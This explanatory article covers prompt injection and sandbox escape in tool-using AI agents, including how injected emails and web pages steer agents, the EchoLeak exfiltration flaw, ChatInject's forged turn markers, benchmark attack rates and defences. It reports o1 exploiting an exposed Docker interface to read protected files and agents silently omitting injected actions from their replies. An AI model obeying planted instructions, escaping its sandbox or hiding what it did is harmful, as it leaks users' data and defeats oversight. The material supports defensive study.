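# Prompt injection and sandbox escape in tool-using AI agents, and how risk registers record them

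## Tool-using agents, prompt injection, sandboxes and risk registers

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) running in a loop with access to tools. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as more text. These agents answer email, search the web, and write and run code.

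The design makes two security failures possible. In prompt injection, text makes the model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. In sandbox escape, code or an agent reaches something outside the isolated computing environment meant to contain it. Organisations that run agents can enter both in a risk register, a maintained list of what could go wrong, how likely and damaging each event would be, and what someone is doing about it.

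### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The developer has already written a system prompt, which contains the assistant's standing instructions and describes its tools. Software joins the system prompt and the user's request into the context, the single body of text the model works from. Some agents also search a document store and add the passages they find. The model may write out some reasoning before it produces a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and its settings. In this case, the call might be a request to fetch the last twenty messages.

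Ordinary software, rather than the model, reads the request, runs it against the mail server and adds the messages to the context. The model then reads the longer context and produces either another tool call or a final answer. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, divides the cycle into six steps: receiving prompts, retrieving documents, reasoning, generating a tool call, executing it, and returning the result.

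Because of that last step, anyone who emails the user can put text in the same context as the developer's instructions. Wang and colleagues treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents and training data as something in between. A conventional program would take such inputs through separate channels. An agent combines them into one sequence, which the model processes as a whole, and marks the boundaries with labels that are also just text. An instruction in an email can therefore pull the model's attention (the internal weighting that decides which earlier words shape the next one) away from the system prompt.

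David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no internal concept of data or instructions, only the next token, or fragment of text. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of its context over others, but this adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

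### Prompt injection: the name and its two forms

Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI model. Goodside asked it to translate into French a sentence that told it to ignore the directions and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison pointed out that this was a security problem, since developers were already building products by pasting users' text into prompts. Within days, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users got it to disclose its instructions.

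By then, OpenAI had known of the flaw for four months. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reproduces the company's first email to OpenAI, dated 3 May 2022, and records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the same order of events and identifies Jon Cefalu as the person who reported the flaw privately. Willison claims credit only for the name, saying "I did not invent it" in a 2023 interview included in his collected posts, *Prompt injection* (2025).

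Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old weakness in software that uses SQL to query databases. If a programmer builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, the visitor can type a command instead, and the database will run it. The fix is to send the command and the username separately, so that the database never reads the username as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note calling this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

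In a December 2025 post, David C argues that the comparison has become dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect a complete fix. The post suggests thinking of the model instead as a confused deputy, an older security term for a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to reduce how often the trick works and how much damage it can do.

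In the 2022 examples, the attacker was the person typing. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this direct prompt injection: the system's main user adds instructions to more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that someone else's agent will later read, such as a web page, an email or a file, and so needs no access to the system.

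Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications that they built around GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They compared letting a model process retrieved text to running a stranger's code. In an everyday example from David C, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in theirs telling the model to approve it for interview.

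A user who injects instructions directly is usually working against the company that built the application, but the victim of indirect injection is often the user, whose mailbox, files and accounts the agent can reach. Research has also shifted toward indirect injection. Wang and colleagues count 20 papers on indirect injection and 17 on direct among the 37 attack papers they collected up to October 2025.

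### Jailbreaking

Prompt injection is an attack on an application built on a model. Willison argued in March 2024 that it can occur only when the application joins trusted text to untrusted text. He was objecting to the common use of the term to mean jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get past the safety filters that restrict what a model will say, for example to make it help with a crime. The usual harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot, but the harm from an injection depends on what the application can do.

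The difference matters to anyone buying protection. A detector trained on jailbreaks may well let through an email that asks an assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The request is not offensive or dangerous in itself, and it would be proper coming from the user.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat software that screens for injections. NIST also groups these attacks slightly differently from Willison. It classes both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as "direct prompting attacks" because the attacker in both is the user, and it treats indirect injection separately because the attacker must control something the model reads.

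### Sandboxes and escapes

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent's actions can reach. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) explain why agents need one in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. In most computer break-ins, the attacker must first find a way to run code on the target. An agent that writes and tests software can already run code because its developer gave it that ability, so security depends on whether the sandbox can contain that code.

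The most common sandbox is the container. Containers separate programs from one another, but the programs share the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Containers start quickly and use few resources, but a flaw in the shared kernel can let a program reach the host. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so a program that takes over that kernel must still break out of the simulated hardware to reach the host. According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest providers typically use slimmed-down virtual machines or an extra protective layer in front of the kernel, while much open-source agent software and many developers' own computers rely on standard Docker containers.

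A sandbox needs to restrict network access as well as file access. An agent with an open internet connection can send out anything it can read, however well the sandbox protects the host. Outbound network control limits which addresses a program inside the sandbox may contact, often to a short list of approved sites.

A sandbox escape is any act by which code or an agent gains access to something its sandbox was meant to block. This includes attacks on the kernel and the use of access that an administrator left open. Marchand and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, needed an outcome they could score in their tests, so they counted an escape when a model inside a container read a particular file on the host. They ran each container inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still inside a second sandbox.

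### How the two threats relate

Prompt injection changes what an agent tries to do, while a sandbox limits what the agent can reach, whoever prompted it. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* includes a demonstration from October 2024 that used Anthropic's demo of its model Claude operating a desktop computer. The security researcher Johann Rehberger put up a web page that simply asked the agent to download and launch a program, which gave him remote control of the computer. On an everyday laptop, that would be a disaster. In a disposable virtual machine that holds no private files and can contact only a few approved sites, the same injection would gain an attacker very little.

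Some injections succeed without escaping the sandbox, though. The assistant that forwards the sales figures is using a mailbox and a sending tool that its user deliberately gave it. David C therefore advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. The traditional remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs, and it applies to an agent's tools as much as to its files and network.

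An agent can escape a sandbox without prompt injection. Marchand and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's 2024 safety documentation for its model o1. Testers had given the model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string. o1 scanned the network and found that the testers had left a Docker control interface exposed on the machine hosting the exercise. It used the interface to start new containers and read protected files. The exposed interface gave the model a route to the answer, and no outsider had planted any text to direct it there. OpenAI's agents went much further in July 2026, when they broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation.

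The problem in the o1 case would be hard to train away, because noticing which tools and connections are available is part of what makes an agent useful. The case also means that neither defence can replace the other. An agent that no attacker could deceive might still leave its sandbox while pursuing a legitimate task, and even a perfect sandbox might not stop an agent from emailing the sales figures to a stranger.

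Researchers who test defences mostly report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the defence in place. Both are needed because an agent that refuses every request would block every attack but complete no legitimate tasks. Results also depend on whether the attack was adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed or tuned it with knowledge of the defence. A defence that stops standard attack phrases may do much worse against an adaptive attack.

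### What a risk register records

If test results like these reach an organisation's managers, they do so through a risk register. The standard American guide is NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025). Each row of the register describes one risk as a scenario: a source of threat, an event, a weakness that lets it happen, the thing affected and the resulting harm. In the guide's own example, which doesn't involve AI, construction work cuts an unprotected cable, the data centre loses its connection, and the financial systems go down.

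The table below explains the main columns, with an invented entry for the email assistant.

| Column | Meaning | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The scenario, in a sentence or two | An outsider's email contains planted instructions, and the assistant forwards confidential messages |
| Likelihood | How probable the scenario is before any new response | High |
| Impact | The consequences if it happens and nobody does anything more | High: loss of customer data |
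| Exposure | Likelihood and impact combined | High |
| Control | A measure that lowers likelihood or impact | The assistant may send mail only to colleagues |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after controls | Moderate: it can still leak messages inside the company |

Real registers also list each risk's priority, the owner who answers for it, the cost of the response and the current status. Layouts vary. Quinn and colleagues' template puts controls under "risk response", and it includes residual risk only if someone updates the register after the response is in place. Quinn and colleagues also distinguish inherent risk, which assumes the organisation has done nothing, from current risk, which allows for measures already taken. The same threat can therefore have different scores in two registers because only one score allows for existing defences.

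The columns suit AI agents reasonably well. Training a model to disregard planted instructions lowers the likelihood of a successful injection, while a sandbox or a narrower set of tools lowers the impact. Dividing the scenarios into rows is harder. An injection that leads to an escape could be one risk or two, and if every row starts with a hostile outsider, the register has no row for what o1 did. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has had to settle these questions in its own register for AI agents.

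For prompt injection, the most important column in a risk register is residual risk. David C tells security teams that some risk will always remain, whatever product they buy, and that they will have to manage it by designing, building and operating their systems carefully. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor place to use a language model.

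## How injected text takes control of an agent, and how often it succeeds

### One injection from start to finish

In an invented example, an employee named Priya has an email assistant that can read her mailbox, search her documents and send mail. Someone outside her company sends her a message that is mostly a delivery update, but a paragraph near the bottom is addressed to whatever software reads the mailbox. It claims that Priya wants the latest sales figures sent to an outside address.

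The attacker controls little beyond that paragraph. They cannot edit the developer's instructions or Priya's request, and they do not know whether she will ever ask the assistant to read her mail. They may also have to guess which tools the assistant has. Some researchers assume a better-informed attacker. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) give the attacker full knowledge of the agent's tools and prompt format, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if its design is public.

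The next morning, Priya asks for a summary of the overnight messages. The assistant's first tool call correctly fetches them. The model's context now holds the system prompt, the descriptions of its tools, Priya's request, its own first call and twenty emails, one of which contains the paragraph. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, its next call searches Priya's documents for sales figures. The assistant often searches her documents, so this call looks routine and the software that carries out the calls runs it. The search adds the spreadsheet to the context, and a third call emails it to the outside address before the model writes the summary Priya asked for.

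By now the figures have left the company. The mail server's log shows an ordinary message from Priya's account, and she has no reason to check the log unless the summary mentions the message.

The attack could have failed in several ways. Priya might never have asked for a summary, the model might have ignored the paragraph or warned her about it, or the attacker might have left something out. In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to draft instructions for simulated attacks and found that about 30% lacked a detail the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale. An agent that obeyed those instructions would have had to stop and ask for the missing detail. A successful injection therefore has to deceive a model that is competent enough to finish the attacker's task.

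### Why the model cannot just ignore instructions in emails

Developers mark the emails as data to keep the model from acting on anything in them, but as Hofer and colleagues point out, nothing in the model's architecture enforces the markers. The markers make the model more likely to treat the text as data, but cannot guarantee it.

Attackers can also imitate the markers. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested a published attack called ChatInject, which puts fake turn boundaries inside a tool result so that the attacker's text looks like a new message. The attack succeeded in 32% of attempts against Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

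Even an unforgeable marker would leave a problem, because the same sentence can be an instruction in one place and information in another. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They inspected the 27,860 matches and found that fewer than half were injections. Such phrases also appear in tutorials, software documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Google's survey *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) used a similar search, and most of its initial matches were also harmless.

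An agent cannot discard every instruction it finds in its data, because some tasks require following them. For example, a programmer may ask a coding agent to install a program by following the instructions that come with it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on tasks that include paying the bill in a named file. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, meaning that the user has authorised the agent to base its actions on what it finds.

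Agents are hardest to protect when the user leaves details of an action to a document someone else wrote. If a user asks for a summary and one of the emails contains a request to send the sales figures, a careful model could notice that the request is out of place. If she asks the agent to pay a bill, the agent has to take the payee and the amount from the bill, so an attacker can change the account number without giving the model any instructions. A rule against using account numbers found in files would block the fraud, but it would also stop the agent from paying bills.

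Most benchmarks use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. Wang and colleagues argue that these benchmarks overstate the effectiveness of any defence that works by isolating the agent from its environment. They built AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of context-dependent task and matching attacks.

### Where injected text comes in

Any text that enters an agent's context can carry an injection. The channels that text arrives through differ mainly in who can write to them and whether a person would notice the injection.

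A site's operator can plant text on its web pages, and so can anyone the operator allows to post. Operators had written about 81% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in their main source, a large public archive of web pages. Contributors of material such as job adverts had written another 18%, and commenters just under 2%. Across all their sources, about 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as notes in the page's code or the headers that a server sends with it. An agent that reads the raw page still sees this text.

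Anyone who knows the address can send an email. Files usually take more effort to reach, but a job applicant's CV goes straight to the recruiter's AI assistant. Zhan and colleagues treat a shared note, which only a few people can edit, as a harder place to plant an attack than a public product review. Wang and colleagues also found attacks through log files, where programs record their own activity. An agent investigating a fault will read the logs, which may contain text that an outsider typed into a web form.

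Some agents operate a computer from screenshots, so any visible text is input, including a pop-up or a caption in a photograph. Three of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed describe attacks that hide instructions in images, where a model can read them but a person cannot see them.

Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. The agent's software puts a description of each tool into the prompt so that the model knows what the tool does. In AgentDojo these descriptions run to as many as 4,000 tokens. If an outside supplier wrote the tool, the supplier's text is in the prompt with the developer's instructions before the agent has fetched anything. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists both tools and data as routes for injection, and warns that an attack may need no input from the user.

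An agent with a memory saves notes from one session for use in later ones. If injected text from an email gets into those notes, it can reappear weeks after the user deleted the email, and by then it looks like the agent's own note. Messages between agents can also obscure where injected text came from. When one agent reads web pages and passes its findings to a second agent that can send mail, an injection in a page can reach the second agent as part of a message from the first, rather than as text from an unknown website.

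### EchoLeak

Prompt injection by email worked against a product already in use at many companies. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found the flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by retrieving passages from their emails, documents and chats. It became public in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the software industry's shared catalogue of security flaws.

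The attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that the email seemed relevant to, the retrieval system added the email to the context along with confidential company material. The instructions in the email could then lead Copilot to put some of that material into a web address in its answer. The software displaying the answer automatically requested the address, and the request carried the data out. The attack did not require anyone to click on anything, or Copilot to have a tool for sending messages.

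The email also got past a filter that Microsoft had built to catch injections. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no customer whose data had leaked this way.

### What is on the open web

The injections on public web pages are mostly much cruder. For its survey, Google searched for known phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion pages each month. Its Gemini model sorted the matches by intent, and people then checked the results. Many were pranks, such as invisible text asking AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. Several injections were meant to keep AI agents away, one by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

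A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and some would have deleted the files on a user's computer. Most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. But it found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google gave no counts, so the increase could be a few pages or a great many.

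Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, or roughly eight pages in every million. Adding results from two search services that scan the internet for connected machines brought the total to 15,387. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the cases. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation.

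They also tested the injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models that received the page as plain text had the highest compliance rate, 8%. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, probably because the model could tell where a sentence came from, such as a comment in the code.

Both surveys probably undercount attacks because they searched for phrases that researchers already knew, and so would have missed a polite, plausible request. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email, so an attack like EchoLeak would not have appeared in either survey.

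### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

Studies can calculate the attack success rate differently. One may count an attack as successful when the agent makes the harmful tool call, another only when the stolen data reaches the attacker. Zhan and colleagues exclude attempts in which the agent produced garbled output, because these show neither resistance nor obedience. This makes their rate higher than it would be if they counted every attempt.

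A low rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 0.99, and 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If a filter catches 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one attack gets through passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, which is why Willison calls such a filter "effectively worthless" as a security measure.

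The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not. If one assistant in 100 always obeys injections and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who sends 100 emails to one assistant chosen at random still has only a 1% chance of success, because that assistant will obey either all of the emails or none. In general, if some targets are easier than others, repeated attempts on one randomly chosen target are less likely to succeed than the formula predicts from the average.

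Repeating exactly the same text may also achieve little. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared 13 models from six providers at temperature zero. This setting makes a model choose the most likely next token each time, so a second identical attempt will mostly repeat the result of the first.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026, show how much repeated attempts can raise an attack's chance of success. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on the model operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and that the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts and be nearly 100% after 200. Attacks therefore evidently failed in some test scenarios however often they were repeated.

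Adaptive attackers, who learn from each failure and change their approach, can also do better than the formula predicts.

### Two early benchmarks

InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both from 2024, set the pattern for measuring injection against tool-using agents. Zhan and colleagues built InjecAgent by pairing each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, which gives 1,054 tests. Every user request makes the agent fetch something an outsider could have written. In one test, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews is an instruction to book an appointment. Thirty of the attacker instructions are meant to cause direct harm, such as moving money or unlocking a door. The other 32 are meant to steal data, which the agent must first find and then send.

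The test starts when the agent receives a poisoned result prepared in advance, as if it had already made the correct first call. The test then records what the agent does next. This takes little compute to run on many models, but it doesn't show whether an agent would make that first call by itself or still finish the user's task.

GPT-4, with a prompt that explained how to use tools and told it to avoid harmful ones, followed the attacker's instructions 24% of the time. The rate rose to 47% when Zhan and colleagues put a fixed, emphatic demand for obedience in front of each injected instruction. The same demand lowered the rate for Anthropic's Claude 2 from 11% to 3%. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained specifically to call tools followed the attacker about 7% of the time, with or without this demand. In the data-theft tests, attacks mostly failed at the first step. The prompted GPT-4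 retrieved the private data in 33% of cases, and once it had the data, it sent it 98% of the time.

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo as a small working world instead. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank, each with data that the agent's tools can read and change. The agent has to plan its own steps, sometimes as many as 18 tool calls, and it meets the injection only if it reads the place where the attacker left it. There are 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases:

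| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated world to see whether the user's task is complete and whether the attacker's goal has been met. Code is used because an injection that deceives the agent might also deceive a language model acting as judge. Utility is reported both with and without an attack, because an injection can do damage by disrupting the user's task even if it doesn't achieve the attacker's goal.

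OpenAI's GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, carried out the attacker's goal in 45.8% of cases when the injection addressed the user and the model in generic terms. Using their correct names raised this only to 47.7%, but a wrong name cut it to about 23%. The paper's introduction says that attacks succeed against the best agents less than 25% of the time, which does not match these results. In the Slack environment, where attackers control much of what the agent reads, 92% of attacks succeeded. One travel goal, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker, never succeeded because the agent tended to do only one of the two.

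Debenedetti and colleagues also noticed that more capable models were often easier to attack. Weak models sometimes tried to follow an injected instruction but failed to carry it out, so their low attack success rates partly reflected a lack of ability.

### Automated attacks in 2026

The 2024 tests used fixed, human-written wording. Hofer and colleagues used software to search for better wording on 80 task pairs from AgentDojo. In their most successful method, one language model writes candidate injections, another scores how far the target complies with them, and the search continues from the best. This method needs no access to the target's internal workings, but it beat a token-by-token method that does.

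The injections succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but in only 4.7% against OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 is much more capable, so the 2024 link between capability and vulnerability does not hold here. But Hofer and colleagues ran the search four times from different starting points, and at least one of the four attempts on GPT-5 succeeded for 30% of the task pairs.

That 30% came from universal injections, which the search had tuned on many tasks. Injections tuned to one task had nearly the same average success rate, 4.5%, but their successes were concentrated on a few vulnerable pairs, and they succeeded at least once on only about 14% of the pairs. An attacker who needs only one success on any pair would prefer universal injections, but the attack success rate alone would not show this difference.

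The strength of the attacking model also made a large difference. Universal injections written by the smaller GPT-5-mini succeeded against GPT-5 0.4% of the time, compared with 4.7% for those written by GPT-5. Safety training sometimes interfered with the attacks. For example, the attacking model occasionally returned a properly formatted injection that contained a warning not to trust the instructions that followed.

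The universal injections never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel environment, which Hofer and colleagues had kept out of the search. Text that the token-by-token method had tuned on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an attacker could not simply use that method to tune text on a free model and expect it to work on those two. The tuned text worked up to 7.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

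### Injections that the user does not notice

If Priya's summary had ended with a line saying that the assistant had also sent the sales figures as requested, she could have raised the alarm. The attack success rate does not distinguish this outcome from a silent theft. Lee and colleagues therefore split successful attacks into overt ones, which the agent's final reply reveals, and covert ones, which it does not. They used a later version of AgentDojo with 949 task pairs, and had GPT-4o read each final reply to classify the success as overt or covert. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with human labels.

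The first analysis covered 2,087 successful injections that used existing attacks. Overt cases, where the agent's reply revealed that it had followed the injected instructions, differed from covert cases mainly in what the agent did after following them. In 71% of overt cases, it stopped there and wrote its reply, which described the last thing it had done. In 68% of covert cases, it returned to the user's task first, and its reply described that work. The agent could therefore omit the attacker's task without trying to hide it, just by reporting its latest work.

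Lee and colleagues then designed an attack to produce covert successes. The table gives the results for agents without added defences.

| Model | All successes | Covert successes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% |

About half to four-fifths of the successful attacks were covert, meaning they left no sign in the reply. The ChatInject attack had almost the same overall success rate on Llama 3.3 70B, 32.1%, but only 2.6% of attempts were covert. A company that relies on employees to notice problems would therefore catch most successful ChatInject attacks but miss most of the others.

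All four models were well behind the leading ones by the time the results appeared in August 2026, so the overall rates are weak evidence about the newest agents. The split between overt and covert may last longer, since it comes from how an agent reports its work. It might not apply to products that show users each step as it happens, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

### What developers report about their newest models

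Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down injection results by setting and number of attempts, revealing large differences between settings that a single score would hide. According to VentureBeat, single attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface, while all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment.

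Newer models have not always been more resistant to injection. CAISS, a group whose work is published by the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. CAISS found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. By September 2026 this had reversed at Anthropic, which described Mythos 5.1 as its "most robust model to date" on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

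OpenAI likewise calls GPT-6 Astra, also released that month, "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both statements compare a model with the same company's earlier ones, and neither includes an attack success rate. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI notes that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same limitation applies to injection tests.

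Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* collects May 2026 scores on the LivePI benchmark for five models from different companies. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6, at 10.7%, compared with 27.2% against OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates for two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, were 16.6% and 27.8%. All five models are older than Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and their scores cannot be compared with the AgentDojo results, which come from different tasks and attacks.

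## Defences that train the model or screen its input

Developers can try to stop an injection by marking the planted email as untrusted, scanning it for signs of an attack, training the model to give it less authority, or checking the action the model proposes before it runs. These defences leave the agent's tools and permissions unchanged, so they work only if a model, either the agent's own or a separate one, responds correctly to text that an attacker wrote. Most did well in their first tests but much worse once attackers could adapt to them.

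### Marking untrusted text

The simplest way to mark untrusted text is to put a symbol before and after it and tell the model, in the system prompt, to ignore any instructions in between. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) call this delimiting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. It is one form of spotlighting, which means altering untrusted text so that the model can keep track of where it came from. Another form, datamarking, replaces every space with an unusual character so that the marking runs through the whole text. A third, encoding, converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits but which a capable model can still read.

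Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation of one instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the model's answer. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in roughly 50% to 60% of cases. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% when the model summarised documents and 8% when it answered questions about them. Encoding reduced it to 0% and 1.8%, respectively.

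Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4, a stronger model, mostly avoided this problem.

These attacks were easy, and the model had no tools to misuse. Hines and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to below 5% by adding a few sample attacks to the system prompt, but they did not trust the figure because the samples and the test attacks drew on the same small set of known techniques.

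They also advised against delimiters because an attacker who learns the system prompt can forge them. To guard against the same problem in datamarking, they proposed choosing a new random mark each time. Five characters drawn from a set of 30 give 30^5, or about 24 million, possible marks, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess the right one.

Hines and colleagues said they did not know why spotlighting works. Google tested a version that inserted a mark after every eight characters of an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to broken-up tokens rather than better tracking of sources. The marks split the tokens of the injected instruction, so the model was less likely to recognise it as an instruction. Google expected the method to be weak against attacks in some languages.

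### Scanning inputs for injections

A detector is a separate model that estimates how likely incoming text is to contain an injection. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, software blocks the text. Many detectors are small classifiers trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. They take little compute to run and can protect any agent without changes to its model. Their main drawback is false alarms, because a lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate text.

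DataSentinel screens input by asking a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains an instruction that the model followed instead. In the original tests, DataSentinel missed almost no attacks in OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark of language tasks, such as spam detection, that don't involve tools.

Detectors that read text in isolation have particular trouble with poisoned tool descriptions, where an attack can look like a routine requirement for using the tool. In *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, Song, Dai and Tao (2026) have a model summarise what a tool's code does and then compare the summary with the description. They treat any instruction in the description that the code does not support as an injection.

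The method classified 93.8% of 503 tools correctly. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for injections in the description alone, classified 54.1% correctly. It missed 60.7% of the poisoned tools but wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the clean ones. Accuracy is hard to interpret on this test set because 377 of the tools were poisoned, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 75%. Song and colleagues also used a fixed set of attacks and assumed that the defender could read the code and that the code was trustworthy.

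### Training the model to rank its instructions

Developers can also train the agent's own model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything that arrives through a tool. The training data includes conversations with injections planted in the untrusted text. In preference training, each conversation comes with two answers, one that completes the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and the model is trained to make the first more likely.

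Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. StruQ, an earlier method, trains a model to take instructions from one part of a structured prompt and treat the rest as data. After training, these defences need no extra model calls while the agent runs.

However, training can make a model more likely to take actions the user did not request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave Meta SecAlign and the original Llama model a tool for sending email and asked them only to summarise messages. When a message falsely stated that the user had already authorised the assistant to reply, the original model sent a reply in 54.0% of cases and Meta SecAlign in 88.2%. When a message said only that an automated reply would be fine, the rates were 49.8% and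 85.1%.

Both models did better on a more conventional set of 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest, and neither sent an email. But when the user asked for warnings about suspicious content, the original model flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta SecAlign only 54.6%. Training a model to disregard injections may also teach it not to mention them.

### Checking actions against the user's task

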